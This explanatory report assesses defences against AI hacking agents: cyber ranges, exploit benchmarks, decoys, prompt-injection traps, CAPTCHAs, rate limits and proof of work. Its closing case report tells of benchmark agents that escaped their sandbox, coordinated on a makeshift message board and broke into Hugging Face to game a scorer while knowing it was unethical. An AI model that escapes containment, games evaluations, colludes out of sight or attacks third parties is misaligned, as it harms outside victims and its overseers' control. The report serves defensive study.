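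The agents were lucky that a router was misconfigured. It accepted connections that only appeared to come from inside the network, so the agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into an outer machine. Network isolation failed because the router did not verify where connections came from. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* adds that AISI's review had missed the error. This weakens the experiment as a test of the intended design but makes it more realistic, since production networks also acquire gaps through errors that reviews miss.

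Other conditions helped the agents too. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well with the simulation software, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Most importantly, the endpoint protection ran without a security team, human or AI. But the agents had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download new tools, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. They built their own tools and tested hypotheses about the systems they encountered, much as a human researcher would. The simulated company also had none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that make many real networks easier to enter.

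*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, is more reassuring about one of the same models. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both results can be right, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. GPT-6 Astra also needed almost 43 hours for a typical run of Zero Energy, so a shorter test could easily miss what it can do.

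In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%. Its score for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Two models' scores on one company's tests are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. If so, monitoring would stay useful for longer than a defence that relies on flaws being hard to find.

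The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 and a half hours, which would give a security team many chances to notice the intrusion if somebody was watching. However, a run of that length could start on a Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning, and the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

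### Protections switched off and on

Zero Energy used one fixed arrangement of defences, so its results don't show how much each defence contributed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this for one family of defences, the protections that stop an attacker from using a memory error in a program to take control of the machine.

The benchmark contains 898 tasks built on known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. It succeeds only if it uses that flaw to run code with privileges it should not have. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 began during a run of this benchmark.

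Several of the protections work by hiding information from the attacker. Address randomisation puts a program at an unpredictable place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. A stack canary is a secret value that the program checks to see whether something has overwritten the data next to it. V8 also has a sandbox, which is meant to confine the damage to one region of memory.

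Wang and colleagues first gave the agents every task with these protections off. They then turned the protections on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved. The totals below combine their results for the three kinds of software.

| Model | Solved with protections off | Solved again with protections on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
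| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

The protections completely stopped the four weakest models, but Mythos Preview still succeeded in more than a quarter of the cases it had already solved. In V8, it still succeeded in 17 of 38. A defence that stops one generation of models completely may therefore stop the next only some of the time.

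The drop probably overstates the effect of the protections, because a model that solves a task once can fail it on a second try even if nothing has changed. The time limit may also explain some of the failures with protections on. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours on the unprotected tasks, it kept solving new ones well after two hours.

ExploitGym also made attacks easier by letting an agent reset the target to a clean state at any time. A secret memory layout limits the attacker's chance of success per guess, so it helps much less when the attacker can keep guessing. On a live server, a wrong guess often crashes the program. An operator who treats repeated crashes as a warning and stops restarting the service automatically could therefore get considerably more protection from a secret layout than the benchmark suggests.

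Repairing the known flaw would not always have stopped the agents. Mythos Preview reached the forbidden data in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 successes. Often the agent had noticed a more powerful weakness nearby while studying the first. Only Mythos Preview succeeded at 56 of the tasks, and only GPT-5.5 at another 26. Repeated attempts help an attacker more when they are independent, and switching between models would thus bring them closer to independence than rerunning the same model.

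Wang and colleagues also tested restraint. OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases, and in the rest the agent never got past reconnaissance. That is a strong result for ordinary prompting on a provider's own service. GLM-5.1, a model whose weights are public, declined only 23 tasks.

### How soon open models catch up

Filters on a commercial service give defenders some time before attackers can run an equally capable model on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the length of this delay. On tasks that test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

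AISI treats the comparison on the ranges as the weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The open models' safeguards barely interfered with testing, so the estimate does not depend on them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task but did it when AISI tried again.

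Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was close behind. In the joint assessment by CAISI and AISI, it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had managed five months before. The gap was much wider in exploit development. On 41 recent V8 flaws, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. The gap differs too much between these tasks to be summarised as a single number of months.

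At a success rate of one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. They would cost roughly $1,000 at $46 a run, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. The missing alarms matter most when attempts are repeated like this, because a real network would still hold evidence of the first 21 failures, and a defender who acted on any of them might prevent the 22nd attempt.

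The Zero Energy results again raise the question of when open models will catch up. The NCSC's Haigh now assumes they lag closed models by four to six months and expects them to have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. His estimate is an extrapolation, and AISI has warned that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Still, a company that replaces its main systems every five years should not base its plans on the safeguards of closed models.

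### Defences that act during the attack

Tests with active or partly active defences are rarer, and their results vary a good deal. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents that test systems by attacking them. In PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, every agent scored zero on the tasks that included a web application firewall, a filter that blocks requests resembling known attacks. The best models have since improved so much that this result is mainly of historical interest.

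The consultancy Booz Allen tested more recent models on a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices. The only documentation the models received was the network's address ranges. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that they met all eight attack goals. In the last test, they took control of a robotic arm and moved it after a human gave approval, which the rules required for any physical action.

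Booz Allen's firewalls, endpoint tools and segmentation (dividing a network into zones and restricting traffic between them) slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often got around these obstacles. They relied mostly on default passwords and on the ordinary commands that the devices were built to accept. One gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, so anyone who controlled it could reach all of them.

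These are old failures of access control and least privilege that a skilled engineer could also have exploited, but the agents were faster. One run went from the outer perimeter to the zone that controls the machinery in just over 16 minutes, so any alert raised in that time would need an automatic response. Changing default passwords is good advice even though Booz Allen sells security services and has an interest in alarming results.

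Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, did include an automatic response. Attacking agents always succeeded in its simulated networks when nothing opposed them, according to its press release *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026). The company then added an AI defender that closed network ports and changed rules during the attack. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, also by Alias Robotics, reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the network. The drop "from 100% to 0%" in the press release is only the best case.

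The theory predicts a result in this direction for a defender with almost no response lag. The size of the effect is harder to trust, because the company makes the defensive software that it tested. Even in the configuration where it did worst, the attacker still won more than half the time. Closing ports can also cut off customers as well as intruders, so a buyer would want to know how often the defender did this on a day without an attack.

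### Agents and professionals on a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professional testers, six existing AI agents and a new agent system called ARTEMIS looked for vulnerabilities in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A live network could include things that the designers of a simulated one would not think to add.

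ARTEMIS, which directs several sub-agents at once and checks their findings before submitting them, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were correct. Existing agent systems did worse than most of the professionals, which suggests that performance depends considerably on the software around the model. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS's main weaknesses were false alarms and tasks that required clicking through a graphical interface.

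The models behind ARTEMIS date from 2025 and are now well behind newer ones, so the ranking probably understates what agents could do on the same network today. But the study measured how well agents find weaknesses, and it provides less evidence about whether they could exploit them without being stopped. Although the network was live, the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged activity that they would normally have interrupted.

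### Decoys and traps

Employees have no reason to log in to a decoy server or use a decoy password, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and false alarms will be rare. The alarm does not depend on recognising an attack, and it works the same way whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent.

Agents that explore widely should be especially likely to touch one. Suppose a network of 20 real machines, about the size of The Last Ones, also contains five decoys that an intruder cannot tell apart from the rest. If the intruder tries five machines at random, the chance that at least one is a decoy is

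$$1-\frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{25}{5}} \approx 71\%$$

With ten machines, the detection rate rises to about 94%. Real intruders do not choose at random, and an agent may learn to recognise a server that nobody uses. Even so, five fake machines are cheap compared with most ways to reach a similar detection rate.

Researchers have also used prompt injection, which criminals use against ordinary assistants, as a defence against intruding agents. It works only on language models. An agent uses the same model to read its instructions and the output of its tools, so it may mistake text that a defender has planted in that output for an instruction.

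*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence that sets up decoy services that look vulnerable and hides instructions in their replies. In its passive form, the instructions disrupt the agent's work. In its active form, they lead the agent to open its operator's machine to the defender. Mantis was more than 95% effective in the paper's experiments, but these used the models of 2024.

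The active form may harm the wrong person. Attackers often work from hijacked machines, so the counterattack may hit another victim. It might also hit the owner of an over-eager assistant, like the one that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. Wasting the agent's time carries much less of this risk.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), extends the idea from decoy servers to text planted in the real systems that an agent examines. The text exploits weaknesses of language models, including their trust in what they read, their limited memory and their tendency to fixate on one route. Depending on its wording, the text can lead an agent away from valuable systems, reveal that the intruder is a language model or keep it busy. A human intruder would see through much of this text at once, which is not true of a classic honeypot.

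These traps may work poorly on the strongest current models. Developers train their models to ignore instructions in web pages and files, because ordinary assistants need that protection, and planted instructions become less effective as this training improves. An attacker can also have a second model screen what the first one reads. A fake credential can still expose an agent that ignores every planted instruction, because any attempt to use the password sets off the alarm. It therefore seems wise to trigger the alarm on contact with the decoy and to treat any confusion in the agent as a bonus.

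Honeypots can also help estimate how many attacks come from AI agents. Palisade Research, which ran the honeypots in *Hunting for AI hackers*, recorded more than eight million attacks on its decoy servers in a trial of about three months that began in 2024. Eight of them, about one in a million, appeared to come from AI agents.

The count is biased low because it misses any agent that ignored the text planted to expose it. It also compares agents with automated scripts, which make enormous numbers of attempts but achieve very little with most of them, so eight capable agents could matter more than a million scripts. The trial is good evidence that agents made up a tiny share of background attack traffic at the time, but it is too old to show their share now.

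### From a test network to a production one

Success in a range proves that a model can carry out a certain chain of actions, but failure proves much less. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, and a later model from the same company passed every run that finished. A network owner whose defences survive a test should therefore date the result and repeat the test with newer models.

A success can mislead if the model had already seen the answer. In their survey, He and colleagues cite a study that found 71 cases of memorised solutions in capture-the-flag contests, the puzzles on which many agents train. Removing those cases lowered the success rate by 29%. He and colleagues also warn that such puzzles tend to overestimate real-world ability. A private test range with no planted attack route avoids most of this problem, which is one reason to give Zero Energy more weight than a public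 benchmark.

The hardest step is generalising from one network to others. A success rate on a single design, even 100%, does not measure the share of companies that agents can break into. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* similarly cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real use. To measure that share, somebody would have to test a representative sample of production networks, and most owners would understandably refuse.

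Staging systems, which are copies of a production system on which engineers try out changes, are a practical compromise. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Owners can use such an exercise to learn about the system that matters to them without putting customers at risk if an agent goes too far.

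For now, general claims about production networks rest on judgement. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks without help, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He did not regard Zero Energy as proof that agents can reliably defeat any hardened organisation, or that they could evade a capable security team. This seems about right, because the experiments support confident claims about what agents do to networks where nobody responds to the attack, but show very little about networks where defenders respond well.

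According to Mathur, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start some agents outside the network and others inside. Using both starting points would show separately how well the design keeps agents out and how well it contains an agent already inside. In a later version, a security team could respond to alarms from the endpoint protection, and AISI could publish the time from the first alarm to containment.

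## Tests of rate limits, CAPTCHAs and proof of work

Unlike a company network, a public website has to accept requests from strangers, but its owner can limit how often they make requests or require some work for each one. These controls seldom block an action outright, but they reduce the number of attempts or make each attempt take more effort. We can therefore work out fairly precisely how much protection they give against an agent that can keep trying indefinitely.

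### What a rate limit counts

Suppose a fixed six-digit code protects an account, and the service accepts five guesses an hour from each network address. An attacker with one address would need almost 23 years to try all million codes. With 10,000 addresses, the attacker needs only

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000 \times 5 \text{ per hour}} = 20 \text{ hours}$$

No address has exceeded the limit. If the service picked a new random code after every guess, the attacker would still have about a 63% chance of guessing correctly in those 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a campaign in which real attackers spread their traffic.

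NIST's cap of 100 failed attempts per account limits the chance of a correct guess to 0.01%, whether the guesses come from one address or 10,000.

But the cap also lets an attacker lock members out, and an attacker with many addresses can do this quickly. At 50,000 guesses an hour, the attacker in the example could disable 500 accounts an hour, or 100,000 accounts in just over eight days. A service can reduce the harm by keeping a separate count for devices that a member has used before, so that a stranger's guesses don't lock the member's own phone out of the account.

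The cap also doesn't protect the service as a whole. An attacker who uses every allowed attempt on 100,000 accounts can expect ten break-ins. Counters on individual accounts won't reveal the attack, but a counter for the whole service will, because the attack takes about ten million guesses. If the whole service accepted only 10,000 wrong codes a day, the attacker would get into about one account every 100 days. But if the service stopped all logins at that limit, an attacker could reach it every morning and shut everyone out, so the service would do better to ask for stronger proof at that point, such as a physical security key.

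A longer secret is often the simplest fix. Using eight digits instead of six cuts the expected number of break-ins from ten to 0.1, and a long random key is infeasible to guess even without a rate limit.

Any limit also has to cover every route to the account. Aitherium, a software company, reports in *Defending Against Autonomous AI Attackers* (2026) that it had built and tested three security filters that its live chat service never called. A limit on a website's login page likewise fails if attackers can reach the same accounts through a phone app that bypasses it.

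### The price of a new identity

In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. The strength of a limit per address, account or customer therefore depends mostly on how hard or expensive it is to get a new identity of that kind.

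If the cap is $L$ actions per identity and each identity costs $k$, an attacker who wants $N$ actions pays about

$$\frac{kN}{L}$$

If a shop lets each free account view 100 product pages a day, a competitor that wants to copy a million pages in a day needs 10,000 accounts. At one cent each, the accounts cost $100, which is no obstacle. If every account requires a phone number that costs $5, the price rises to $50,000.

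The shop could also raise attackers' costs tenfold by cutting the cap to ten pages, but many honest customers look at more than ten products. A cap that tight would annoy them every day, rather than once, as a request for a phone number does. Neither measure helps much if attackers can buy stolen accounts for less than the price of a new one, and any action the shop takes against those accounts then affects their real owners.

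### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites require one before actions such as opening an account, so that each new account takes some human attention.

CAPTCHAs have changed several times because programs kept learning to solve them. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence from distorted text to grids of photographs and then to small logic games. In 2023 Searles and colleagues found that programs were generally faster and more accurate than people at the common types, and in 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used a program to solve every challenge they faced from Google's widely used photograph test. Those programs were specialised, and general-purpose agents took longer to catch up. On *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a collection of 20 puzzle types, the best agents solved only about 40%, according to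 *CaptchaMind* (2026). Less than a year later, Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved one common type every time and a harder one, Bingo, in 80–90% of attempts.

Many websites also check how a visitor solves the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated these checks with rules about clicks, drags and the order of steps. The table compares the same eight puzzle types with and without those rules.

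| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers that also passed the behaviour rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

The rules helped, but at a pass rate of 45%, an agent that can keep trying needs just over two attempts on average. Even Opus would need only about four. A CAPTCHA that multiplies the attacker's work by four usefully slows mass registration but does little to stop an agent that needs only one account. Song and colleagues' rules are also simpler than a commercial bot detector, which may use a visitor's history across many sites.

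These scores may not last, because nobody had trained the agents for the test. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on worked examples, which raised its score on their puzzles from 11.4% to 70.5%. Further practice against an automatic checker brought it to 71.7%. Three commercial models without this training scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and people scored 94.1%. Before training, the small model almost never solved the 16 puzzle types that required pressing a submit button, mostly because it didn't submit an answer, so much of its initial weakness had little to do with vision.

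Zhang and colleagues also let the trained model try each puzzle five times. It solved 86% of them at least once, but would have solved 99.8% if each attempt had an independent 70.5% chance of success. Evidently there were some puzzles it could not solve. A website that gives a new puzzle of a random type after each failure loses this advantage, because the agent will soon get one it can solve. Limiting the number of failed puzzles would help more than making each puzzle slightly harder.

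New puzzle designs can restore the gap between people and agents for a while. Liu and colleagues invented 27 puzzle types that rely on, for example, motion, shadows or memory across several steps. People solved nearly all of the puzzles, while the agents' success rates were below 10%. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only the types that agents found hard in preliminary tests. They also generate most puzzles automatically, together with the solutions. This gives a website an endless supply of fresh puzzles, but an attacker with access to the generator could use it to produce endless training material of the kind that improved Zhang and colleagues' model.

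CAPTCHAs also cannot distinguish a criminal's AI agent from a customer's. A CAPTCHA that stopped every agent would block both, and if it used Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, it would also reject about six in 100 attempts by real people.

### Proof of work

Proof of work requires computing time from visitors instead of attention. Before the service acts on a request, the visitor's machine must find a number that, when scrambled together with a value from the service, gives a result starting with $b$ zero bits. This takes about $2^b$ attempts on average, but checking the answer takes only one. Xu and Li (2026) note in *Proof-of-Agentness* that services can protect their own capacity by committing resources to a connection only after the visitor's machine has solved such a puzzle.

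Researchers first proposed proof of work as a defence against spam. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, then compared the result with a large internet provider's records. A puzzle that hard would also have stopped many legitimate senders. They calculated a similar difficulty when they assumed that spammers would steal computing time from other people's machines.

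Proof of work returned in 2025 with Anubis, a free program that websites put in front of their pages to keep AI crawlers away. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated that a crawler using a free cloud machine could solve the puzzles of all the roughly 11,500 sites then running Anubis in about six minutes, and that each solution would give it access for a week. His estimate of the time is right if each puzzle takes 65,536 attempts and the machine makes about two million a second. Defenders of Anubis replied that it did reduce the load on their servers, because many crawlers never ran the puzzle program.

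Anubis can stop crawlers that cannot run a web page's code, which helps small sites that pay for their own traffic. It gives no comparable protection against an agent that uses an ordinary browser, because the browser solves the proof-of-work puzzle automatically.

Even a much harder puzzle adds little to the attacker's costs. Suppose each guess at a login code requires one second of computing on the attacker's processor, at five cents per processor-hour. The ten million guesses in the earlier attack on 100,000 accounts would cost an extra $139, or about $14 for each account taken. A member whose phone is ten times slower than that processor would wait ten seconds to log in.

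A puzzle can cost an agent more if solving it requires a language model, and *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025) explores reasoning puzzles of this kind. Xu and Li's version hides the facts needed to answer a question in a long generated passage. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, each question costs about 0.8 cents, nearly 600 times as much as the one-second hashing puzzle.

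Xu and Li designed their test to let agents in and keep simple scripts out, so an unrestrained agent would pass it as easily as any other. They also warn that an attacker who sees enough questions may work out the templates behind them and write a simple script that passes. Few people would want to read a long passage every time they log in, so the test suits services meant for agents better than a public website.

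### Asking crawlers to stay away

A website owner can also use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to read only certain pages and to wait a set time between requests. The file does not enforce these instructions, so compliance is a fairly direct measure of restraint.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks and recorded what visiting bots did. Average compliance was 62% with a rule to wait 30 seconds between pages, but only 26% with a rule that most bots stay away entirely. Some bots were already waiting 30 seconds before the rule was added, so part of the 62% was not a response to it.

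Compliance varied widely around the averages. The main crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic obeyed the full ban every time, while headless browsers, which are browsers controlled by programs and run without a screen, complied about 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found signs that some bots used other bots' names, so a violation in the log may not be the work of the company named there.

More recent figures come mostly from TollBit, a company that sells monitoring and licensing to publishers and so benefits from alarming numbers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of requests from AI bots ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year was 30%. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of the AI agents that fetch single pages for users reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of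 2026. Because this figure counts agents rather than requests, the lower percentage doesn't show that behaviour improved.

AI companies disagree about when robots.txt applies. OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply when a person has asked for the page, whereas Anthropic says all its bots respect it. TollBit counts every request to a page that robots.txt disallows as a violation, whatever the operator's policy.

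The agent's instructions affect compliance at least as much as robots.txt does. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit this in robots.txt or their terms of service. When given only that instruction, five agents almost never complied with the prohibition, and the sixth, Grok, complied on 11% of the sites. A reminder that most sites have such policies hardly helped. Compliance rose above 70% for the GPT, Claude and Gemini agents when the researchers pasted the rules into the prompt, but the agent's user, not the website, writes the prompt.

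When the researchers told the agents to ignore the sites' rules, Grok still followed the rules on 0.6% of sites and Claude on 99.7%. But Claude also refused on 98.5% of the sites that had no such rules, so it was apparently responding to the wording of the request rather than to the rules.

Imperial and colleagues gave similar tasks to 180 people, who complied at rates comparable to the agents'. This suggests that people are about as likely as agents to respect such notices, though an agent can visit a million pages where a person would copy one.

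About 30% of the websites in the study had a protection service that blocked the researchers' scraper, so they had to collect those sites' terms by hand. A robots.txt file can't block a scraper, but it is still worth having because it is free and informs crawlers designed to comply. An owner can also list a page there that nothing else links to and treat any visit to it as a warning, as with a decoy server.

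### When a few requests are enough

Rate limits, CAPTCHAs and proof of work all rely on the attacker needing to make many requests. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation needed one request, and a thief with a valid password needs one login. Aitherium, a vendor, argues that a limit of 100 requests a minute is irrelevant to an agent that can reach its goal with three well-chosen ones. It gives no measurements to support this, but three requests would fall well below the limit.

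The table shows how much different charges would add to the cost of guessing codes on 100,000 accounts, and to the cost of an attack that needs three valid requests. The prices are assumptions, and the token count comes from Xu and Li.

| Charge per request | Ten million guesses | Three valid requests |
|---|---|---|
| One second of computing at 5 cents an hour | $139 | Less than 0.01 cents |
| A 1,647-token puzzle at $5 per million tokens | About $82,000 | 2.5 cents |
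| A payment of 0.1 cents | $10,000 | 0.3 cents |

Since the guessing attack yields about ten accounts, the language puzzle would raise the cost to roughly $8,200 per account, enough to make the attack unprofitable for most criminals. No charge that customers would tolerate would deter the three-request attack. If an attacker expects to gain $1,000, the service would have to charge more than $333 per request.

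Rate limits can still slow an agent that needs many requests to find the few that work, which gives the monitoring team more time. After a break-in, caps on outgoing data or irreversible actions can reduce the damage. But if the agent already knows which request will work, only an access check that refuses that request will keep it out.

### Signed agents, verified people and payment

Web Bot Auth is one of several proposals to make identities harder to fake. An agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public one. This prevents the use of borrowed names, which Kim and colleagues observed. It also lets the website's owner set a single limit on all of an operator's requests, however many addresses they come from, and know whom to complain to.

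Xu and Li point out that such a signature authenticates the claimed identity but does not show what is acting under it. An over-eager assistant would send properly signed requests, and so would a thief with a stolen key. An attacker can also omit the signature and pose as a human visitor. Signatures therefore keep bad agents out only if the website can recognise unsigned automation, which is the problem CAPTCHAs were meant to solve.

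Classifying visitors by their behaviour can help somewhat. In an experiment with 12 people and nine automated configurations on a shopping site, Xu and Li's classifiers distinguished people, scripts and agents with 95.8% accuracy on average. However, the sample was small and the experiment gave the agents no reason to evade detection. At the same error rate, a site with a million human visits a day would misclassify about 42,000 of them.

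Signatures could still give operators with a business to protect a strong incentive to follow the rules. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, plans to withdraw trusted status from bots that abuse its rules, and calls this "a deterrent with teeth", according to PPC Land. Since September 2026, it has also blocked agents by default on new customers' pages that carry ads. Blocking agents will cost website owners more as more of their customers send AI assistants to their sites. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, presumably from a small base.

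Personhood credentials address the Sybil problem more directly. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their identity, and the website could then apply its limits per person. In the shop example, the competitor would need 10,000 people's credentials. If people rented them out for $20 each, copying the catalogue would cost $200,000 instead of $100.

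But a real person can hand a personhood credential to an agent, as the gym member in effect did with his account. The credential would have correctly confirmed that a human was behind the cancelled reservation. It would also exclude anyone no issuer recognises, so a service that everybody needs could hardly require it.

A website can charge for each request without knowing who sent it. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents to obtain a website's consent and pay for access, because a site can only state a preference in robots.txt. Unlike proof of work, payment compensates the owner and doesn't penalise people with slow phones. Companies haven't settled on how to charge. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare moved in July 2026 from charging AI companies for each page they crawl to paying publishers when an answer uses their content. The new model may be fairer to publishers, but it doesn't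 charge for requests, so it does nothing to slow an attacker.

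## Case reports: the Hugging Face intrusion and other agents that left their tests

Rate limits and puzzles do little against an attacker who already has a valid credential, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had several. The intrusion is unusually well documented because Hugging Face, a team of outside researchers and the company that ran the agents have each published an account.

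OpenAI's agents were working through the ExploitGym benchmark, without their usual filters, when they escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package store that OpenAI hosted for them. METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had improvised a message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

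### Why the agents chose Hugging Face

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to a passage from its investigation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR thinks their main aim was to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that they couldn't solve as instructed. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

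Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the right answers. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents thus attacked Hugging Face largely to get around an obstacle that did not exist. This fits poorly with economic models of attack, in which effort depends on the target's value to the attacker. A company may reasonably conclude that it holds nothing an attacker would want, but an agent may mistakenly conclude otherwise. Some agents even hoped that Hugging Face's servers might control the programs they were supposed to attack, though they found no evidence of this.

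In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board soon joined in.

### From a user's credential to an administrator's

On Friday 10 July, an agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset. OpenAI counts 14, all with permission to publish on the platform, while METR counts two working ones. Hugging Face's login check accepted them because they were genuine and belonged to accounts with that permission.

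Hugging Face might have found these credentials first, because the dataset was on its own platform. A service can search its public pages for its own tokens and cancel any it finds. Hugging Face also had an earlier opportunity on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents found six other exposed user tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform, in what OpenAI describes as an unrelated run.

Hugging Face's production machines automatically opened new datasets to prepare previews. The agents built datasets that made those machines expose their secrets and later run commands. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, explains that a check on datasets' data sources covered remote addresses but not the machine's own files.

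The table follows the intrusion from there. Its times come from OpenAI's report and two summaries of Hugging Face's timeline, Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) and the one by noze.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | The control involved |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds users' credentials | Login checks accept a valid credential from anyone |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A production machine reveals its configuration, including secrets | The check on data sources did not cover local files |
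| Saturday, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a production machine | The machine treated part of a dataset as code |
| Saturday, 19:53 | The agents take full control of a server | The cluster accepted a program that asked for access to the whole server |
| Saturday, 20:23 | The agents read 136 production keys | One stored object contained them all |
| Saturday, 22:43 | The agents gain administrator rights in internal clusters | A shared internal credential had those rights by mistake |
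| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | The agents download private source code | The private network around it accepted a stolen key |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recorded action | Hugging Face had cut off network access |

The shared internal credential belonged to a connector, a program that links several server clusters. A provisioning error had put the connector's account in the group with unlimited administrator rights. noze considers this error more important than any of the previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also attributes most of the agents' progress, once they could run code, to exposed service credentials. The agents still needed the flaws in dataset processing to reach those credentials, but a connector with narrow permissions would have given them far less access.

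OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative and server-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They got the connector's credential sooner, about six and a half hours after the first command by Hugging Face's time of 22:43, or about eight hours by OpenAI's "around midnight". Either time would be fast for a person who also had to learn the layout of an unfamiliar network.

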